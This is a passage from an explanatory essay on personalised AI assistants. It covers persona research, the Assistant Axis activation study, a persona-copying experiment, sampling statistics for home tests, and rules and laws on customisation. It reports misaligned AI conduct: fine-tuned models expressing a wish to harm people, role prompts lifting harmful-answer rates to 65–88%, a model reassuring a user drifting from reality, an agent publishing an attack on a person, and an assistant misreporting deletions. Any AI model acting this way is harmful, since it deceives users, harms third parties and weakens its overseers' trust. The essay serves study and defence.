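Whether a hobbyist's result applies to a deployed assistant also depends on what produced it. Marks and colleagues treat the Assistant as one of many characters that a model can simulate. In their account, every training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, so training a model to give a certain answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it.

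In one experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure code that nobody had requested, and the models surprisingly also expressed a desire to harm people. Somebody who secretly adds flaws to a program is more likely to be malicious, so the training examples were evidence of a malicious character. When the examples included a request for insecure code, the wider change did not occur, because writing it was then just following instructions.

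Fine-tuning on private messages could change a model's character in similarly unexpected ways. If a builder's texts to old friends are full of mock insults, the model might become ruder about everything, or less willing to help. We would learn something about the builder's training data from this, but little about the assistant the builder started with.

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's character accounts for everything an assistant does. All the assistant's goals might belong to the character, with the underlying model working like a neutral simulator. Replacing the character would then replace the goals, so a home-made character would reveal little about the default one. At the other extreme, the model might have its own goals and merely play the part of the Assistant. Those goals could then also show up under a home-made character, and hobbyists might be the first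 to see them.

One experiment suggests that parts of the default character can affect what the model writes for other speakers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to decide between a task that Claude tends to prefer (heads) and a harmful one (tails). The model had to continue the user's message rather than reply as the Assistant. In one version, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The pattern held over many variations, while the model from before post-training was usually close to 50–50. Marks and colleagues say one possible explanation is "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes, but they think the experiment fits several accounts of where the preference comes from.

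### Drifting away from the Assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The researchers listed 275 characters, such as a lawyer, a jester and a ghost, and wrote five sets of instructions for each. The models answered 240 questions under each set, which gave 1,200 answers per character. The researchers averaged the activations over the answers in which the model had taken on the role, and did the same for the model's normal answers. They then defined the axis as

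*v* = (average for the default Assistant) − (average for the other characters)

An answer's position on this axis measures how much the model is behaving like its usual self. Characters such as consultants and reviewers are near the Assistant's end, and bards and ghosts are near the other. The main way the characters varied was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92, so findings about drift may apply to more than one model.

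To see when models drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing. They drifted when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one such conversation, Qwen told a user whose family was worried, "You're not losing touch with reality."

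The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. This is good evidence for the Clever Hans problem in chatbots: a builder who keeps asking a model what it really feels pushes it towards an unusual answer, even without meaning to. But the result also supports hobbyists, because it shows that a default assistant can change character in an ordinary conversation, without a deliberate attack.

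Drift from the Assistant doesn't always do harm. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Across many characters, distance from the Assistant correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52).

To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers limited how far the activations could move along it:

*h* ← *h* − *v*·min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

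Here *h* is the model's activations, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is their position on the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose *v* has length 1 and τ is 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and moves the position back up to 5. With this limit, Qwen and Llama gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to prompts that told them to play a harmful character, and they did no worse on the general tests. Anyone with enough computing power can try this on an open model, but not on ChatGPT or Claude.

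The study tested three models with simulated users. None of the models was among the most capable, and none used step-by-step reasoning in the tests. The study therefore gives hobbyists a plausible mechanism to look for in deployed assistants, but it doesn't show how far those assistants drift.

### When a custom character reveals the default one

A simple role instruction leaves much of a model's default character in place. When Lu and colleagues told models to be a lawyer or a debugger, the models typically took on the work but still described themselves as AI. When the researchers pushed the models' activations away from the Assistant persona, the models adopted the role as their identity, and Qwen, playing an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

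Telling a model to play a strong role can replace its default character without changing its weights. When asked harmful questions directly, the three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of them. When told to play a character who would comply, they gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5%. A hobbyist who tested only the character would learn what the model can be made to do, but would get a badly wrong idea of how the default assistant behaves.

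Comparing several characters helps separate these cases. Suppose a builder's digital twin flatters its owner. If the default assistant, a pirate and a strict headmistress also flatter the owner, the habit probably comes from their shared training. If only the twin does, the builder's data or instructions are the more likely cause. The goblin example falls between the two, because the Nerdy personality exaggerated a habit that the default assistant also had.

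Sometimes an odd output doesn't come from any character the model is simulating. Marks and colleagues note that a model asked to repeat one word many times can lapse into text that resembles its training data. Such output may show that the simulation has failed. Even if it sounds eerie, it is poor evidence of a hidden personality.

### Copying a persona from one model to another

In 2025 people shared prompts that made GPT-4o act as an "awakened" being, and some tried to move their chatbot's persona to other models, generally without much success. Researchers took one of these prompts from Reddit and ran a controlled test of whether fine-tuning could help move the persona to another model.

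The researchers first trained GPT-4o on 224 conversations that suited the persona. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then interviewed the trained model about what a copy should preserve, and the model answered in character. Claude turned the answers into a specification, which the two models used to produce 50 new conversations. The researchers used only these 50 to train a fresh copy of GPT-4o and, separately, Llama 3.3 70B.

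They measured the result by asking each model, without the persona's instructions, to rate seven descriptions of its identity from −2 to +2. The score is the rating of the awakened identity minus the average rating of the other six. Untrained GPT-4o scored −1.08, the first trained version +0.88 and the copy +1.38. Llama's score barely changed, from +0.25 to +0.42.

The researchers also showed the first trained model pairs of answers and asked it which answer was its own. A score near 50% means it did no better than chance.

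| Source of the other answer | Correct choices in 50 trials |
|---|---|
| The same model with the same instructions | 52% |
| The GPT-4o copy with the persona's instructions | 58% |
| The Llama copy with the persona's instructions | 52% |
| The GPT-4o copy without those instructions | 98% |
| Untrained GPT-4o with the persona's instructions | 22% |

The 58% in the recognition test is weak evidence that the training copied anything, because untrained GPT-4o with the right instructions (last row) seemed more genuine to the judge than the judge's own answers did. The instructions therefore provided most of the likeness. The ratings are better evidence of copying through training, at least for GPT-4o, but they come from only four trials per model.

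The researchers also rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing that an earlier version favoured exaggerated answers. With 29 correct choices out of 50, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 72%, so the original and the copy could still differ noticeably. A third set of 50 conversations, based on a specification that Claude wrote without interviewing the persona, would have been a useful extra control.

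The experiment also does not show that a persona could spread this way by itself, because the researchers chose the goal, paid for the training, and supplied both the method and a more capable helper. It is still far more informative than a screenshot of an "awakened" chatbot, because it includes the comparisons that reveal its weaknesses.

### Three odd replies in twenty

Suppose that a builder asks a home-made companion the same question in 20 new conversations, and it discourages the user from seeing friends in three of them. The observed rate is 15%, but the true rate could be very different. If it is *p*, the probability of exactly *k* odd replies in 20 is

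C(20, *k*)·*p*ᵏ·(1 − *p*)²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 20 replies are odd. At a true rate of about 3%, three or more odd replies would turn up only 2.5% of the time. At about 38%, three or fewer would be just as rare. The usual 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 3% to 38%. With 30 odd replies in 200, the observed rate would be the same, but the interval would shrink to about 10% to 21%.

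Finding no odd replies in 20 conversations is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a fault affects a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing none in 20 is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%. A fault that affects one conversation in eight could therefore go unnoticed. To rule out a rate of 1% with the same confidence, the builder would need about 300 conversations without an odd reply.

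Suppose the default assistant gives no odd replies in 20 while the companion gives three. That is still weak evidence of a difference, because if the two systems were equally prone to the fault, all three odd replies would come from the companion about 12% of the time.

These calculations assume that the conversations are independent. Twenty replies in one long chat don't count as 20 runs, because each reply affects the next. Trying many questions and reporting only the most striking result also invalidates the calculations. With 20 unrelated questions and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

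### Controls for a home experiment

The builder of this companion should decide in advance what counts as discouraging the user from seeing friends, and how many conversations to run. A reply such as "You could stay in tonight" is ambiguous, and knowing which system wrote it could sway the builder's judgement. Someone who doesn't know which system wrote each reply should do the scoring.

The main comparison puts the same questions, in the same order, to the companion and the default version of the same model. A third version should have a different character but instructions of similar length, because any long instructions might change the answers. If the companion uses memory, a fourth version could keep its character and use a stranger's memories. If it uses fine-tuning, the builder can train another copy on somebody else's writing, with permission. These comparisons show whether the character,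 the personal information or the training itself changes the answers.

The builder also needs to check whether the wording of the questions is producing the fault. The builder could ask "Should I see my friends tonight?" in half the conversations and "You'd rather I stayed in, wouldn't you?" in the other half. If the fault appears only after the second question, the builder has probably cued it. For faults that develop slowly, the builder can write all the user's messages beforehand and send the same ones to every version, so that no version gets warmer replies than another.

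To learn about a deployed assistant, the builder has to repeat the test in the app, with an ordinary user's settings, and then through the API. Alternating between the versions over several days makes it less likely that an update or a faulty server will affect only one of them. The builder should record the date, the model's exact name, the settings and the full instructions, and keep every transcript, including the dull ones. Publishing them all, with private details removed, lets someone else repeat the test from a different account.

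## Who should decide how far a system may be fitted to its user?

A user can adapt ChatGPT or Claude only as far as the company behind it allows, and the company has to obey the law. In *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues proposed a way to divide these decisions between governments, companies and users. They wrote it before ChatGPT had a memory and revised it in 2024 as *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment of Large Language Models to Individuals*.

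### Benefits and their matching risks

Kirk and colleagues pair most benefits of personalisation with a risk that comes from the same feature.

| Who is affected | Benefit | Matching risk |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Gets results with fewer prompts | Does unpaid work for the company by giving feedback |
| The user | Gets more useful answers | Comes to depend on the system |
| The user | Gets answers that respect their values | Has their biases reinforced |
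| The user | Controls how the system behaves | Ends up in a category they did not choose |
| The user | Feels understood | Treats software as a person and confides too much |
| Society | Serves people with disabilities or minority dialects better | Leaves behind those who cannot afford the technology |
| Society | Represents more worldviews | Divides people into groups that rarely hear each other |
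| Society | Lets more people shape how models behave | Lets some of them build tools for fraud or abuse |
| Society | Makes workers more productive | Replaces some of them |

The risks of lost privacy and of environmental harm from extra computing have no matching benefit. Kirk and colleagues do not rank the risks by likelihood or severity. Much of their evidence comes from social media and recommendation systems, because few personalised language models existed at the time.

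Some users also have to put more effort into feedback than others. When researchers asked an early OpenAI system what a wedding looks like, its answer favoured Western and American customs. Users from other cultures have to correct answers that already suit Americans. The system could infer the user's culture instead, but Kirk and colleagues warn that inferring traits makes profiling more likely. Asking for explicit ratings avoids some of this profiling but does more to reinforce the user's existing tastes.

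### One request and three tiers

Kirk and colleagues' framework has three tiers. The first covers answers that are very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence, which the company that provides the model must block. In the second, that company, or another that builds a product on the model, adds its own restrictions and requirements. It might stop users from giving the assistant far-right or far-left values, or require the assistant to present several viewpoints on whether to legalise cannabis. The third tier leaves everything else to the user. A later tier can never override an earlier one, so a user cannot get bomb-making advice by listing it as a preference.

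Suppose Ines writes "Never contradict me" in her standing instructions. No law forbids that wish, and a company might allow it. If she calls a film a masterpiece, the assistant can agree, because only her taste is at stake. If she writes that twice the dose of paracetamol on the packet is safe, a company rule about accuracy should make the assistant warn her that this dose can damage her liver. If she asks it to agree that her neighbour deserves a beating and to write him a threat, it should refuse under the first tier.

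The company therefore can't settle the matter by approving or rejecting the setting once, because the model has to apply the tiers in every answer. In the tests of sycophancy, models often failed to separate a user's tastes from facts. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a refusal suits the first tier, while a warning, an explanation or an offer of support may be enough for the second.

The framework is clearer about who decides than about what they should decide. Kirk and colleagues concede that they have no full set of principles for deciding whether a rule belongs in the first or second tier, beyond putting illegal content in the first. They also assume that companies will act in good faith or that regulators will make them do so. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can host an openly released model, so one person can be the model provider, the application provider and the user.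 If Ines did this, the second tier would offer no protection, because she would be setting her own limits.

### Who should have the last word?

An advantage of bounded personalisation is that people can use it without agreeing about values. A conservative and a socialist can each have an assistant that suits them, as long as both accept the same facts and the same limits on harming others. Kirk and colleagues suggest that several schools of political philosophy could support personalisation within limits. But the limits would differ from school to school. Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, Ines could surround herself with agreement if she hurt nobody else, while Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas might object that her choice weakens her community.

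The second tier also gives companies a lot of discretion, which they may use to serve their own interests. Gwern reports that OpenAI has started to block requests to write in a named author's style, apparently because it fears copyright claims. Such a rule may be sensible for the company, but it doesn't protect the user.

Gwern accepts that company constitutions and terms of service may be appropriate, particularly for widely deployed superintelligent systems. But he wants "freedom from optimization pressure" inside a private Guardian Angel, his proposed imitation of its user. People will do much of their thinking with such a system, as they might in a diary. Nobody would accept a diary whose manufacturer could edit the entries. A company that steers one user can also steer millions in the same direction, and few of them would notice. Gwern adds that users would be right not to trust an ordinary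 chatbot to represent them in politics, because it would bring its own biases.

Unlike a diary, however, a personalised system can send messages. The OpenClaw agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh harmed someone who had never agreed to its settings, so the user's privacy cannot exempt the system from rules about how it treats other people. Outside steering is also hard to remove altogether. A Guardian Angel starts from weights that somebody else trained, and its drafts influence what its user writes next, which then becomes training data. After a year, neither the user nor the designer could easily tell which preferences came from the user.

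The main argument for protecting users from their own settings is that a user's state of mind can change while the setting stays the same. Ines may choose "Never contradict me" when she is well and still have it on when she becomes unwell. Someone who is becoming delusional may be especially keen on an assistant that doesn't argue, so their approval of the setting is weak evidence that it is good for them. Kirk and colleagues also don't assume that a model fitted to its user serves interests the user would endorse on reflection.

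Overruling people has drawbacks too. The assistant has to guess who is vulnerable, which may require intimate data, and it will sometimes guess wrong. Coach, a home-made AI therapist, became too argumentative after its designer told it to object more. Adults can also reasonably claim the right to make bad choices that affect only themselves.

One compromise is to apply protective changes immediately and delay risky ones. If Ines wants more warnings, she gets them at once. If she wants no warnings about her health, the change takes effect after a day, once she has confirmed it. She still makes the final decision, but she cannot remove the protection in a single bad night. This would not help somebody whose judgement is impaired for weeks, so a provider would still need a few fixed rules for responding to signs of a crisis.

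### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, promises to maximise users' freedom to customise the assistant where this is safe and feasible. Each rule has an authority level. Users and developers can override lower-level defaults, but nobody outside OpenAI can override root-level rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives an example of each. A hard safety rule applies when a user asks for help with a bomb, but the model should generally comply when a user asks to be "roasted", because the rule against abuse is only a default.

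Rules against flattery have been defaults too. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi's commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Don't be sycophantic" and "Do not lie" as user-level rules. If they are still user-level, Ines can switch them off, and so can a company that builds a companion app on OpenAI's model. An earlier OpenAI announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, describes this freedom as deliberate, saying that users and developers can fully customise the model within the platform's limits.

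OpenAI treats emotional reliance more strictly. The October 2025 version added a root-level section that discourages language likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. OpenAI also says it does not aim to increase revenue or time spent with its products at the user's expense. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), in August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false premises, such as Ines's belief about paracetamol, and what relationships they may have with teenagers. For users under 18, OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* calls for extra care with romantic roleplay, self-harm and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

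Anthropic's constitution for Claude also lets companies adjust Claude's defaults and lets users adjust them further within the limits those companies set. Users can ask Claude to swear or to give harsh criticism. They can also ask it to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal problems, if there is no sign that they are at risk. Claude should examine a request to loosen a safeguard more carefully than a request to tighten one. This resembles the compromise above, but without the delay.

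The constitution is stricter about honesty than the OpenAI rules that Zvi lists. Claude should not tell even white lies. It could use gentler wording with Ines, or role-play a scene in which everyone agrees with her, but it should not sincerely agree with a false claim. Nor should it flatter users or exploit their psychological weaknesses. Users may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who only wants working code can leave the programming to Claude, but someone who has said they want to learn should get help with learning.

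These documents describe how developers intend their models to behave. *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between developers' promises and their models' behaviour. One of its examples is the GPT-4o update, which was sycophantic even though OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI built to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. Tests run by outsiders would be more convincing, and published rules at least give outsiders something to test against.

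### What the law requires

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban applies only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and manipulation counts only if it appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision. An assistant that gradually moved Nora from long essays to celebrity gossip would probably be legal, but one that persuaded an indebted user to gamble away their savings might not be. The ban can apply even if the company did not intend the harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also state that a system can learn manipulative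 techniques in training without anyone planning it, as the models in Williams and colleagues' experiment did.

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. It defines them as systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The operator must make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could think otherwise. It must also have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that it is not human. People injured by violations can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

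The definition could include a general assistant such as ChatGPT, since many people use it for company and its memory helps it sustain a relationship. Chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service are exempt. But the law does not limit how much a companion may remember or how much it may flatter an adult, so Ines could legally have the assistant she wants.

China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft, which the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025, covered services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with the public. It barred providers from designing these services with the goal of addicting users or replacing social contact. It also required providers to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and to have a human take over the conversation if a user clearly expressed an intention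 to commit suicide. The final rules may differ from the draft.

The Chinese draft goes furthest towards protecting users from their own choices, but it also reduces their privacy. Providers had to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, so companies had to find out who was vulnerable in order to follow the rule against exploiting vulnerable people. The draft partly addressed this by letting users delete their conversations and requiring separate consent before a provider trained models on sensitive personal information.

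Data-protection law covers inferences as well as facts the user supplied. Under the GDPR, a European can ask for a copy of an inferred profile, have inaccurate data corrected, and in many cases object to its use or have it deleted. The right to move data to another service covers only data the person provided, not the company's inferences, so Ines could take her chats to a competitor but might have to leave her profile behind. California's privacy law also treats inferences used to create a consumer profile as personal information.

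These rights are easier to apply to text than to weights. A per-user adapter is a fairly simple case, because the company can delete one person's file without touching anyone else's. A system such as LINEUP is harder, because it learns shared corrections from many people. Deleting one user's eight numbers would not remove what the shared part had learned from that person's writing.

None of these laws does much to limit a model that someone runs at home for private use.

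| Law | Assistant with memory | Model run at home for private use |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | Covered, if significant harm is likely | The user is exempt, but a supplier of the system may not be |
| California's companion law | Covered, if it can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Probably not covered, because nobody is offering a platform |
| China's rules, as drafted | Covered, if it imitates a personality and interacts emotionally | Not covered unless offered to the public |
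| GDPR | Covered | Exempt while the use is purely personal |

The exemptions are reasonable for people who experiment on themselves, but harder to justify when the data includes other people. Jan Kirchner trained his model on friends' messages as well as his own. The GDPR's household exemption probably covers the model while he uses it as a private notebook, but probably not a version on a public website. Criminal law still applies at home, so keeping a companion private does not protect an owner who uses it to write threats.

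### Do the proposed safeguards work?

The Future of Privacy Forum recommends measures that companies can adopt without waiting for new laws. It reports no test results for them, though some are still easy to assess.

It recommends asking for consent before personalising and letting users withdraw that consent and delete memories. Companies should test whether a deletion really removes the information or only suppresses it temporarily. Outsiders can test this too, by telling the assistant an unusual fact, deleting it everywhere, and then asking questions in new chats that the fact would help answer. The Forum warns that the assistant may wrongly describe what it has done, so asking it whether it has forgotten is not enough.

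Limits on collection and storage almost necessarily reduce leaks, since data that was never stored can't be leaked. They also make the assistant less useful. For example, Claude does not remember a gluten allergy by default. Processing data on the user's own device reduces the number of companies that hold it, but the Forum accepts that this may be impossible when the assistant needs a large context window or complex reasoning. It also doesn't reduce sycophancy, which doesn't depend on where the data is processed.

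Gwern thinks American law protects data at home better than data held by an ordinary cloud service. But he expects Guardian Angels to run on encrypted, tamper-proof servers, because most people don't want to maintain a server and a home computer is exposed to relatives and thieves. This encryption would make outside supervision harder, because the provider couldn't read conversations to check for signs of a crisis. Any safeguard against harm would then have to run inside the private system, where Gwern would give only the user control.

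The Forum also suggests that companions state clearly that they are not human and have no feelings, and perhaps avoid the word "I". Such a notice can correct a mistaken belief, but many people attached to a companion already know that it is software. Someone who has designed a Replika character and paid for its personality traits, for example, will probably learn little from it. A notice about advertising may be more useful, because users often miss advertisements in a chatbot's answers. The Forum also wants companies to be open about how they make money from personalisation.

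The evidence for time limits is weaker than it seems. The four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI linked heavy use to loneliness but could not show which caused the other. If lonely people use these systems more because they are lonely, a limit might take away a comfort without helping them. The Forum would apply limits mainly to minors and vulnerable people, and it acknowledges that checking users' ages creates privacy risks. A trial that randomly assigned daily limits could measure their benefit.

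Of the Forum's suggestions, pushing back against harmful beliefs has the most direct experimental support. Warnings about unreliable memories reduced sycophancy in tests by Bensal and colleagues, and a short reminder reduced harmful answers in tests by Guo and colleagues. Both studies measured what models wrote and did not follow users to see whether they made better decisions. Too much pushback can lead people to switch memory off, ignore the assistant or move to a companion that agrees with them, so a company should measure how many users leave as well as how the answers change.
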